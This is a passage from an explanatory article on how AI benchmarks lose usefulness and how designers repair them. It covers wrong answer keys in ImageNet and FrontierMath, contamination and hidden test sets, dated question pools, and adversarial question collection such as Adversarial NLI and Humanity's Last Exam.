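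This finding is compatible with that of Recht and colleagues, though the two seem to conflict. They copied the labelling procedure along with the rest of the test's design, so a model that had learned the quirks of that procedure would keep its advantage on the new photographs. Repeating a test can reveal overfitting to its questions, but detecting overfitting to the way its answers are marked requires an answer key made by a different procedure.

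Beyer and colleagues also used the new labels to compare models with people, a more telling comparison than the earlier headline. They scored the original human labels against the new ones, as if the originals were a model's answers, and several models scored higher. When a recent model disagreed with the original label and only one of them matched the new labels, it was more often the model. They concluded that the original labels were near the end of their usefulness, but that the photographs could serve for years with new labels.

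In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) have since relabelled all 50,000 images with seven trained annotators. They judge about 12% of the original labels wrong, including 3.8% on images that show nothing from any ImageNet category. A third of the images show objects from several categories. The correction changes some rankings. EfficientNetV2 leads Google's SigLIP2-g by 87.1% to 86.7% on the old labels but trails it by 88.2% to 89.0% on the new ones. General-purpose models such as GPT-5.4, which nobody trained specifically to reproduce ImageNet's labels, gain five or six points. Part of each gain comes from more lenient marking, because any of an image's correct labels now counts.

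### The arithmetic of wrong answer keys

Suppose that a share e of a benchmark's answer keys is wrong. Let a be the share of the correctly keyed questions that a model solves, and m the chance that its answer matches a wrong key. Its score is then:

score = a(1 − e) + m·e

A perfect solver (a = 1) almost never matches a wrong key, so if a fraction e of the keys are wrong, it scores about 1 − e. If 10% of the keys are wrong, for example, errors in the test will hold perfect models to about 90%. A model that solves 90% of the questions with correct keys will score about 81%, and dividing by 0.9 recovers its real success rate.

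The correction is safe only when m is close to zero, which is true for questions whose answers are long numbers but not for ImageNet. Volkov and colleagues found that the old label is wrong on 4,150 (8.6%) of the 48,114 images that show at least one ImageNet object. A model that always named something in the picture could therefore match at most 91.4% of the old labels. The best model they tested, EVA-02, matches 91.3%.

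EVA-02 still gets about 3% of the correctly labelled images wrong. It can reach 91.3% only by agreeing with some of the 4,150 mistaken old labels, and the published figures imply that it agrees with at least 1,370 of them, or a third. It may have memorized the test images, or it may have learned the same mistakes from ImageNet's training images, which went through the same labelling. One photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, an American snake that to a non-expert looks almost identical.

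### The FrontierMath audit

FrontierMath began in 2024 as 300 original problems in three tiers, and Epoch AI added 50 harder ones as Tier 4 in July 2025. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, QbitAI, 2026) compares Tier 1 to hard undergraduate and olympiad problems and Tier 3 to the exploratory research of a new doctoral student. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote the Tier 4 problems, each of which draws on up to several weeks of their own research and has one checkable answer.

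By October 2025, the gains from running models repeatedly on the lower tiers seemed to be leveling off. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports 32 runs of GPT-5 on the 290 private problems. A single run solved 29% on average, and all 32 together solved 46%, but the last doubling in the number of runs added only 1.5 points. Across every run of every model, AI had solved 57% of the problems at least once. Epoch AI estimated that even unlimited runs would solve less than 70%. It knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and had originally estimated 7%, but it allowed for 10% to be safe, which left about 20% of the problems out of reach for the models of the time.

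The allowance was far too small. OpenAI found more errors than expected while testing its models, and Epoch AI began its own audit. According to henry, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 searched for suspect problems, and mathematicians then reviewed each one. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that most of the flags were probably valid. The corrected version came out on 12 June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of the problems.

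| | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Problems left | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |

If a third of the problems were marked in a way that made a correct score impossible, a perfect solver would have scored 67%, just under the 70% that Epoch AI had estimated as the limit for 2025 models. Many of the problems that seemed too hard for those models may therefore have been faulty. The similarity between the two figures doesn't prove this, because 70% was a rough upper estimate and a flawed problem can still be solvable.

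For the same reason, it would be wrong to put e = 0.42 into the formula and conclude that the old ceiling was 58%. A problem can contain an error and still have a correct answer key. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records several kinds of fault from January 2026. In one Tier 4 problem the grading program was wrong, and Epoch AI could re-mark the answers it already had. In another the problem statement was wrong, so the models had to try again. A public sample problem had a misprinted statement, and several models had correctly solved the problem as printed. An ambiguous statement can still lead most solvers to the intended answer. Only faults that cause a correct solution to be marked wrong lower the ceiling, and counting them requires reading each problem.

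Repairs like these can reorder models. After the re-marking, five versions of OpenAI's models had the first Tier 4 problem right. Only GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 on its "high" setting solved the second after Epoch AI corrected it. GPT-5.2 on the more expensive "xhigh" setting did not. One problem out of 48 is worth about two percentage points, enough to swap adjacent models on a leaderboard.

The effect of the full audit is harder to separate from progress in AI. Before the audit, models had solved 20 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems at least once, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. On the corrected problems, henry reports single-model scores of 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 90.2% for Claude Fable 5 and 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Newer models and better questions both contributed to the rise. Measuring how much each contributed would require running the same models on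 both versions.

### What it means that Tier 4 is saturated

Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no AI had solved. At launch, fourteen months earlier, the best score had been about 5%, and Epoch AI had written that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. Having every problem solved at least once is a different standard from a high score, because it counts successes by any model on any attempt. Astra's own score of 97.6% corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems.

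Tier 4 also meets the usual definition of saturation. Claude Fable 5's score corresponds to 37 of 41 problems. With so few problems, a gap of three is only about 1.4 standard errors. Without the repair, readers could not have seen how close these scores are to the ceiling.

A model can reach a correct answer without doing the intended mathematics. At launch, models had solved three Tier 4 problems between them by relying on true assumptions that they had not properly justified. GPT-5.4 Pro later solved one apparently by using a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was quite close to his own. Pantone's assessment of the solution is better evidence of mathematical ability than the correct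 answer alone.

### How far repair can go

Repairing FrontierMath's Tier 4 did not keep it useful for long, since the corrected test was saturated within about three months. Volkov and colleagues point out that most researchers still report ImageNet scores on the 2012 labels, six years after Beyer's team published better ones. Switching would mean retesting old models, and the different sets of corrected labels disagree with one another.

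The new answer keys aren't final either. Volkov's annotators began by marking every visible object, but stopped when the labels came to depend on how far each person zoomed in. Trained annotators accepted GPT-4o's answer about half the time on a set of difficult images where it had disagreed with them. Tests built from ImageNet need repair too. Volkov and colleagues compared the labels in two of them with answers on which two strong models agree. They estimate that at least 436 of Recht's 10,000 new images are mislabeled, and at least as many of the 18,574 ObjectNet images they examined.

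Using AI models to find errors makes an audit of this size practical, but it can bias the result. If reviewers check only the questions where strong models' answers differ from the key, nearly every correction will raise those models' scores. Wrong answers in the key that the models match will remain, and EVA-02 alone matched more than a thousand wrong labels on ImageNet. Beyer's team took this risk when they kept every label on which all the models agreed. Reviewers can limit the bias by also checking a random sample of the questions where the models' answers match the key.

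## Keeping the test questions hidden

Correcting an answer key doesn't help if models have already seen the questions and answers. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which presents a tool for searching very large text collections, reports that 27.7% of the questions in MMLU and 16.2% of those in the newer MMLU-Pro were contaminated when checked against one widely used set of training data. A copy in the training data doesn't always raise a model's score, but once the questions are public, it is hard to tell how much the copies helped. Designers can avoid most of this uncertainty by never publishing the questions.

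### Who gets to see the questions

A benchmark can have up to three sets of questions, as the ARC puzzles do. The public set shows developers the format and lets outsiders judge the questions' quality. Designers don't publish the semi-private set, but they send its questions to the companies whose models they test, because most leading models run only on their owners' servers. The fully private set never leaves the designers' control.

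To keep a test set fully private, designers have to run the model on their own computers, without an internet connection. They can do this only if the developer publishes the model or hands over a copy. Most leading models can't be tested this way, so designers have to trust the companies not to collect the questions from their servers' records.

### Why designers limit submissions

Even a well-kept answer key leaks a little information each time the designers report a score. Suppose that a test has 100 yes/no questions and a developer submits random answers. The expected score is 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the developer submits many random answer sheets and announces only the best result, the score rises with the number of tries:

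| Random submissions | Expected best score on 100 questions | Expected best score on 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 58% | 52% |
| 100 | 62% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 66% | 55% |

On new questions, the developer would be back at 50%. Statisticians call this adaptive overfitting, because the developer uses feedback from the test to adapt to it. Combining the submissions works better than picking the best one. Without reading any questions, the developer can take 100 random answer sheets and reverse every answer on those that scored below 50%. Each sheet then matches the key on an average of about 54 questions, and a majority vote of the sheets will score about 79%.

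Designers can defend against this by limiting submissions, rounding the scores they report or writing a longer test. Honest developers face a milder form of the same problem whenever they compare several versions of a model on a test and keep the best. The harm is not always large. Researchers who rebuilt the ImageNet test after years of heavy reuse found little sign of it.

Keeping test questions hidden doesn't prevent a company from training its model on similar ones. The company can pay people to write thousands of problems in the style of the hidden test. The model's score should then rise whether the model has become better at the subject or has only learned to handle that style of question, so a higher score doesn't show which of the two happened.

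### GSM1k: a fresh twin for an old test

Designers can also use a hidden test to measure how far contamination has inflated the scores on a public one. In 2021, OpenAI released GSM8k, a set of about 8,500 school-level arithmetic word problems. By June 2024, top models were scoring above 95% on it. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested models on GSM1k, a new, closely matched test they had built at the data company Scale AI.

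The comparison is fair only if the new problems are as hard as the old ones. Annotators wrote the new problems without help from language models, using three GSM8k problems as examples and aiming for a set number of solution steps. Reviewers discarded any problem on which a second person got a different answer. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed all the reviews, and the team then dropped 170 more so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8k. The remaining 1,205 problems cost about $180,000, including the experiments to check that they matched GSM8k.

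People who tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem among five succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people in another group solved an average of 4.1 problems from GSM8k and 4.4 from GSM1k, so the new test may be slightly easier. Two language models trained on data from before GSM8k also scored similarly on both tests, but this check is weaker because one of them solved less than 1% of the problems on either test.

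| Model | GSM8k | GSM1k | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd (based on Mistral 7B) | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 |
| Mixtral 8x22B Instruct | 87.2% | 84.6% | −2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | +0.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 |

The largest drops were among smaller models, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every size. The leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed no clear drop, although noise could hide a real drop of a point or two. Results for single models also depend on the prompt, so they are less reliable than the pattern across families. With different worked examples, Llama 3 8B's drop shrank to 2.3 points, while the drop for one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro grew from 0.5 to 3.5 points.

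The leading developers may have removed GSM8k problems from their training data more carefully, or their models may be able to solve such problems even if they haven't seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. They point out that Mistral Large was the only model in its family without signs of overfitting, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for just one model. If they are right, hiding the questions of a nearly solved benchmark will correct the scores of weaker models more than those of the leading models.

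Leaked questions don't fully explain the drops either. Text is usually more predictable to a model that has trained on it, so the team measured how predictable the GSM8k test was to each model. Models with higher predictability tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd lost 7 points even though the test wasn't especially predictable to it. The Llemma models' training data included a few GSM8k problems, but they showed almost no overfitting. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers trained on data resembling GSM8k or chose the version of their model that scored best on it. A twin can detect these practices only if the gains don't carry over to new problems of the same kind.

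Scale AI had to send GSM1k to the companies whose models it tested. It held back a few more problems that it could use later to check for a leak. It also promised to publish everything once three independently developed open models reached 95%, or in June 2025 at the latest. The problems are now public as Scale AI's *gsm1k*. Such a promise makes secrecy easier to accept, because outsiders know when they can check the questions.

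### Replacing questions on a schedule

Some designers publish their questions but keep adding new ones. For *LiveCodeBench*, Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) collected programming problems from three competition websites and recorded the date of each contest. They score a model on problems that appeared after its training data ends, or after its release if the developer hasn't published that date, so the model can't have memorized them.

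Comparing scores by problem date also reveals contamination. DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model solved about 60% of the May 2023 problems from the website LeetCode and almost none of those from September. Mistral's Codestral scored 36.5% on problems up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones. Harder contests are unlikely to explain these drops, because GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 and several other models scored fairly steadily over the same months. Scores on problems from AtCoder, another of the websites, were also fairly stable, which suggests the DeepSeek models had trained on LeetCode problems in particular.

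A fair ranking has to use problems that are new to every model, so adding a newer model leaves fewer problems to use. To include the DeepSeek models, Jain and colleagues had to drop all problems from before September 2023, which left 349 of 511. The method also fails if the supply of new problems stops. *USA* (September 2026), a paper on training language agents, uses a version of LiveCodeBench whose latest problems date from April 2025. None of those problems is certain to be new to a model with more recent training data.

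*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark that replaces about a sixth of its 1,000 questions each month and withholds the new ones for a month, so about a sixth of the questions behind the public ranking are always private. Many replacements take little work to make. In one task, a program inserts spelling mistakes into newly published scientific abstracts, and the model must correct them without changing anything else. To limit running costs, the team planned to test at most 50 models on 200 questions a month.

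White and colleagues replace the oldest and easiest tasks first. This keeps scores away from 100%, but it also means that 60% in one year is not equivalent to 60% in another. The mix of subjects has changed too. LiveBench started with six categories, and *Position* (2026), a paper on claims of state-of-the-art performance, analyses results in seven. LiveBench's very high saturation index shows that regular replacement has not kept the leading models' scores apart.

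### Do hidden tests stay useful for longer?

Akhtar and colleagues found that public and private benchmarks were about equally saturated, so they advised designers not to rely on private test sets alone. But their study included only four private benchmarks, too few to show whether secrecy delays saturation.

About 48% of all the benchmarks in the study were saturated. If secrecy made no difference, all four private benchmarks would still be unsaturated about 7% of the time by chance, so even that result would not have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If secrecy halved the rate of saturation, two or more of the four would still be saturated about a quarter of the time. The comparison is good evidence that hidden tests don't always stay useful, but it can't rule out a large benefit from secrecy.

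Even a larger sample would not show whether secrecy works, because saturation and contamination are different problems. Models that master an ability should reach the top of a hidden test too, and designers can then have more confidence in the result. Akhtar and colleagues recommend regular updates, including hidden subsets that designers rotate, which is sensible even though they have so little data on private tests.

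### The dispute over access to FrontierMath

A hidden test requires the public to trust its owner. Epoch AI told the mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath's problems to sign non-disclosure agreements and to avoid discussing the problems by email. Many of them did not know that OpenAI was paying for the work. The LessWrong forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* pointed out that Epoch AI first acknowledged OpenAI's support on 20 December 2024. OpenAI announced its o3 model the same day and claimed a score of 25% on FrontierMath.

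Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from naming OpenAI until around that time, and that it should have negotiated harder for openness. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had access to all the problems and solutions except for a set of 50, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions with anyone else.

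OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train its models on the FrontierMath problems. Several commenters argued that a written promise would not have been enough. A company with its own copy of a test can score every experimental model and keep the changes that raise the score, without ever training on a question. This is adaptive overfitting, and the company can run the test as often as it likes. OpenAI has denied using FrontierMath to guide the development of o3, but outsiders can't check this.

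The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Besiroglu said a separate private set still made independent testing possible. But Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said his team was still developing that set, so the independent check was missing when it would have been most useful. Glazer believed o3's score was genuine but could not vouch for it until Epoch AI had run its own test.

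Epoch AI has since compared OpenAI's models on the problems whose solutions the company had and on those whose solutions it did not. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives the figures for GPT-5 Pro, Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* those for GPT-5.2 Pro, and Epoch AI later published the same comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro:

| Model | Problems | Solved, OpenAI had the solutions | Solved, solutions held out |
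|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (two runs combined) | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

If access had raised the scores, the models should have done better on the problems OpenAI had than on the held-out ones. On Tier 4 they did worse, and Epoch AI found no evidence of overfitting in GPT-5.2 Pro's results. That is reassuring but not conclusive, because the held-out problems may have been easier. Running a model from a company without access on both sets would help show whether they were.

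On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on the 53 held-out problems. The difference is not statistically significant, but with so few held-out problems the margin of error is about 15 points, so the result is consistent with both no advantage and an advantage of more than 20 points. All four comparisons date from before Epoch AI corrected the problems in June 2026.

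Secrecy probably made the errors in the original problems harder to find. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* states that only 12 of the 338 remaining problems are public. OpenAI could examine most of the others, but mathematicians elsewhere could not. Publication would not have guaranteed early correction, since MMLU's answer key has been public for years and still contains mistakes. A designer who wants to keep questions hidden can at least state from the start who has access and pay independent experts to review the questions.

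Epoch AI does not hide the questions in its benchmark of open Erdős problems, so outsiders can inspect all of them. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that Epoch AI can correct for contamination afterwards by leaving out the problems solved before a new model's training data ends and comparing all models on the rest. This correction puts older models at a disadvantage. GPT-6 Astra, for example, solved two problems, and its score will be zero once their solutions are public and Epoch AI leaves them out.

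## Collecting questions that current models fail

Hiding a test's questions keeps its scores valid, but models can still improve until they solve it. Some designers therefore use adversarial collection, selecting questions that current models get wrong. This guarantees a low score at the start but makes the score harder to interpret, because a model can fail a question through lack of ability, bad luck or an error in the answer key.

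### One round of Adversarial NLI

In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), Nie, Williams and colleagues had people write questions meant to fool a live model. NLI is natural language inference, the task of judging from a short passage whether a statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. The best models already scored above 90% on standard tests of this task.

A crowd worker received a passage and a target label, such as "definitely incorrect", and wrote a statement to fit. The model classified the statement immediately, and the worker saw the probability it gave to each label. If the model predicted the target label, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round of collection and ten in later rounds. If it predicted a different label, two other people checked the statement, and a third broke the tie if they disagreed.

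In one case, the passage explained that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons. The worker wrote that melee weapons are good for both hand-to-hand and ranged combat, and the model accepted this as correct. One checker called the statement neither correct nor incorrect, but the other two agreed with the worker that it was incorrect, so it counted as a valid model error.

The researchers built the round's test only from valid errors. They trained a new model on the rest of the round's examples, including those that had not fooled the old one, and started again with new passages. BERT was the target in round 1, and stronger RoBERTa models were the targets in rounds 2 and 3. Guessing scores 33% on each test:

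| Model and extra training | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, none (target in round 1) | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| RoBERTa, round 1 (target in round 2) | 68.7% | 19.3% | 22.0% |
| RoBERTa, rounds 1–2 (target in round 3) | 71.2% | 44.3% | 20.4% |
| RoBERTa, all rounds | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
| BERT, all rounds | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% |
| XLNet, all rounds | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% |

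BERT's first score on the round 1 test is zero by design, because the test contains only examples that BERT got wrong. In later rounds, the team switched at random between several copies of the target model, so its score could be above zero. Training on a round's examples raised RoBERTa's score on that round by about 25 points, but people could still fool the retrained model.

Writers had to work harder to find the model's errors in round 2 than in round 1. Valid errors fell from 18.3% of the examples to 8.1%, and the average time needed to find one rose from 199 to 355 seconds. This error rate measures progress better than the test score does, because it includes the examples the model got right as well as those it got wrong. Nie and colleagues point out that the rate is comparable between rounds only if the writers are equally skilled and the passages equally hard. In round 3, which added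 news, fiction and other kinds of text, the rate rose slightly to 8.6%, although it fell to 6.9% on passages from Wikipedia.

### Dynabench's case for a moving test

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned this procedure into a public web platform with four language tasks. Kiela and colleagues argue that a system in critical use must handle the worst cases, so its average accuracy on ordinary examples is much less interesting. In one task, models judged whether a text was positive, negative or neutral. Valid model errors made up 35% of the examples people wrote for it, although some researchers considered the task solved. *Dynatask* (2022) later made it easier to add tasks to the platform and to revise them as models saturate them.

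The platform's hate-speech task provides some evidence that repeated rounds also make models better in general. Trained analysts wrote messages to trick a hate-speech detector, and the team retrained it after each of four rounds. The final model scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests, and beat the models that HateCheck's designers had tried. This is stronger evidence of general improvement than a rising score on the analysts' own messages, because HateCheck did not consist of this model's past errors.

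### Leaving the selection to a program

Designers can also automate the search for hard questions. *SWAG* (2018) describes a test in which a model reads a video caption and picks what happens next from four endings. One is the real next caption, and a language model wrote the other three. The designers chose the wrong endings by adversarial filtering. They split the questions at random, trained simple classifiers on one part to recognise machine-written endings, and replaced the easily spotted endings in the other part. They repeated this until the classifiers' accuracy fell from 60% to nearly the 25% expected from guessing.

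People scored 88% on SWAG and the first models scored less than 60%, but BERT soon passed 86%. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found in *HellaSwag* that BERT still scored 74.8% when it saw the endings without the caption. BERT had learned to recognise the style of the machine-written text, which the simple classifiers used to filter SWAG had failed to detect. The team built HellaSwag with a better text generator and used BERT itself as the filter. People scored 95.6% on the new benchmark, and the largest BERT model scored 47.3%.

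Zellers and colleagues also planned for what to do once models solve HellaSwag. They would build another test in the same format, using the newest models to generate and filter the wrong endings, and call the task solved only when this became impossible. That standard is unusually clear, but it could also be met because the generator had become too good. On the video captions, people at first scored only 60%, and the team had to replace machine-written endings that people found realistic. If every generated ending were plausible, nobody could build the test, even if models still lacked common sense.

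For the image benchmark ImageNet-A, the designers filtered whole questions. They downloaded photographs of objects from ImageNet's categories and deleted any that ResNet-50, a widely used model, classified correctly, as well as any for which it gave the correct category more than a 15% probability. This left 7,500 photographs. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports that such photographs reliably fool other models too.

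### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known recent test of this kind. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected its 2,500 questions from specialists in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. The designers first tried each question on several leading models. They accepted an exact-answer question only if every model failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if no more than one model answered correctly, to allow for a lucky guess.

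When Humanity's Last Exam launched, OpenAI's o1 had the best score, 8.3%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. The designers thought models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025, and by 12 February 2026 Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 48.4%. LLM Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam* ranks Claude Mythos Preview first among 74 models, with 64.7%. The top of that ranking omits GPT-6 Astra and other leading models from late 2026, so the current best score is probably higher.

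These scores may not be directly comparable. According to Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, other rankings often leave out models that use tools, or mix results on the full exam with results on only the questions without images. Still, a rise of more than 50 points in little over a year suggests that selecting questions that models failed kept the exam difficult for only a short time.

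### How bad luck looks like difficulty

Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each question in a pool correctly, independently on each attempt. The designers run it once on 1,000 questions and keep the 200 or so that it fails. Based on that run, the model scores 0% on the new test. If they run the same model again, it will answer about 160 of the 200 correctly, or 80%. The apparent gain of 80 points comes entirely from the selection. The same effect helped make SuperGLUE's opening score too low.

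Running the model several times before selecting questions helps separate bad luck from difficulty. If the designers keep only questions that the model fails twice in a row, about 40 remain, and requiring three failures leaves about 8. The remaining questions are no harder than the others, and the model will still answer 80% of them correctly on a new run. But the designers can see from the small number left that they have almost no hard questions.

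A real pool will also contain some questions that the model cannot answer. If there are 200 of these and 800 that it answers correctly 80% of the time, the selection works as follows:

| Runs the model must fail | Unlucky failures kept | Truly hard questions kept | Score on the record | Expected score on a new run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 200 | 0% | 36% |
| 2 | 32 | 200 | 0% | 11% |
| 3 | 6 | 200 | 0% | 2% |
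| 5 | fewer than 1 | 200 | 0% | 0.1% |

Three runs remove most of the false progress in this example. They help less if the attempts are not independent, such as when the same unsuitable prompt spoils all of them. Designers can also run the model once more after selecting the questions and publish that score as the starting point. The test will still contain some easy questions, but the starting score will no longer be artificially low.

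Phan and colleagues measured the models again on the finished exam. They attributed the scores above zero to randomness in the models' answers and warned that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. The rise from 8.3% to 64.7% is far too large for randomness to explain, and the 8.3% already includes lucky second attempts. Newer models may still have an advantage over o1, because the designers did not select questions that the newer models had failed.

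### Why the filter collects wrong answer keys

Repeated runs do nothing to remove questions with wrong answer keys, because a capable model will fail them every time. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 keys in a pool are wrong and that the model never matches a wrong key. If the designers keep every question that the model appears to fail, the share of wrong keys in the test depends on how good the model is:

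| Model's accuracy where the key is correct | Real failures kept | Wrong keys kept | Share of wrong keys in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 98% | 19 | 50 | 72% |

A pool with few labeling errors can therefore produce a test with many, and the problem gets worse as models improve. In Adversarial NLI, checkers confirmed about 62% of the model's apparent errors in round 1 but only 49% in round 2, when the target model was stronger. Without the checks, up to half of the round 2 test questions could have had wrong or disputable labels.

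The checks on Humanity's Last Exam were less thorough. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to verify the answer fully. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited the chemistry and biology questions and found that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers. In later checks by Phan and colleagues, experts disagreed with 15.4% of answers across the exam and about 18% in chemistry and biology. Even these lower figures are high for an exam on which a few points can decide which model is called the best.

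Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba, which develops its own models, examined all 2,500 questions in *HLE-Verified* (2026). They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions that had contained an error in the wording or the answer. If the whole gain came from those questions, they make up roughly a quarter of the exam, far less than the 46% that the team revised. The team used AI models' answers as part of the evidence in its review, so the corrections may favour models slightly, as in the relabelling of ImageNet.

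The audits also cast doubt on the human baseline. Live Science reports that experts score around 90% in their own fields, but even an expert who answered every question correctly would score below 90% in any field where more than a tenth of the answer key is wrong.

### Is the test fair to the model used as the filter?

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that collecting a model's failures is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. Keeping only the questions a model fails removes those that test what it already does well, including skills that the task requires. A later model could then get worse at those skills without scoring lower. They also note that any model that makes mistakes would score zero on a test made entirely of its own mistakes.

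They also warn that researchers could climb the ranking with models that are "different without being better". In the earlier example, a second model that is as good as the 80% model but makes unrelated mistakes would score about 80% on the test made from the first model's failures, while the first has a recorded score of 0%.

Phang, Chen and colleagues measured this effect in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). They filtered four language tests with each of 18 models in turn. For each model, they trained many weak classifiers on that model's internal representation of the questions, then removed the questions that most of the classifiers got right.

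Filtering with stronger models lowered nearly every model's score, so the remaining questions were hard for other models too. But the filtering model's own score fell the most. Almost every model dropped several places in the ranking when it was used as the filter, and none rose. The order of the other models also changed from filter to filter. On MNLI, a standard inference test, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and most scores were so close that a few answers could change the order. Stronger filters also left more questions on which the original human labellers had disagreed.

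Questions written by people appear to produce a similar bias. In Adversarial NLI, workers wrote round 1 to fool BERT and rounds 2 and 3 to fool RoBERTa. After training on all three rounds, RoBERTa beat BERT by 16 points on round 1 but by less than a point on rounds 2 and 3. Phang and colleagues consider the evidence on human-written tests too limited for a firm conclusion, because few such tests exist and they involve few target models.

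HellaSwag seems to be a counterexample, but its results do not show that the comparison between models was fair. The largest BERT model had the highest score even though it was used as the filter, and another model fell from 59% on SWAG to 33% on HellaSwag. These results support the view that failures carry over from one model to another, and Zellers and colleagues took them as a sign that a test built against the best model is hard for all models. But BERT was much stronger than most of its rivals, so it could have lost several points to the filter and still come first.

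Defenders of adversarial collection accept part of the criticism. Kiela and colleagues recommend targeting several models with different designs, so that the quirks of one model don't determine which questions enter the test. They also recommend scoring models on all earlier rounds and on good fixed tests, to check whether a model has lost an old skill. They admit that they cannot guarantee fairness to models that don't exist yet. Phang and colleagues agree that a mixed group of filters may reduce the unfairness, but they expect it to cost much more and the excess of disputed labels to remain.

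The stronger argument for collecting questions that models fail is about cost. An example for Adversarial NLI cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 to $0.64 for the standard inference tests, and Kiela and colleagues argue that the extra money is worth spending if the test lasts longer. Ordinary questions also become less informative as models improve. Bowman and Dahl calculate that distinguishing a model with 98.1% accuracy from one with 98% takes about a hundred times as many questions as distinguishing 81% from 80%. They conclude that designers need harder or much larger tests with reliable labels, but they do not accept that a model should choose the questions.

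They do see a place for adversarial contests alongside a conventional benchmark. People would try to fool each of several models, and the organisers would compare how difficult each one was to fool. Every model would face questions aimed at its own weaknesses, so none would be at a disadvantage for having served as the filter. The organisers would have to make sure that people tried equally hard against each model, and repeat the work for every new one.

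## Retiring a test, declaring success, or keeping it for other questions

Instead of continuing with new, corrected or hidden questions, designers can stop testing. People use the word "retire" for several different decisions. A designer who ends a test because models have mastered the task needs evidence that high scores reflect the ability. If the designer ends it because the test is faulty, the models' real ability remains unknown. A developer may also stop publishing its scores but keep running the test privately, for example to check that a new model hasn't lost an old skill. Readers need to know which of these decisions was made, and they can't tell just from the disappearance of a score.

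### The last ImageNet competition

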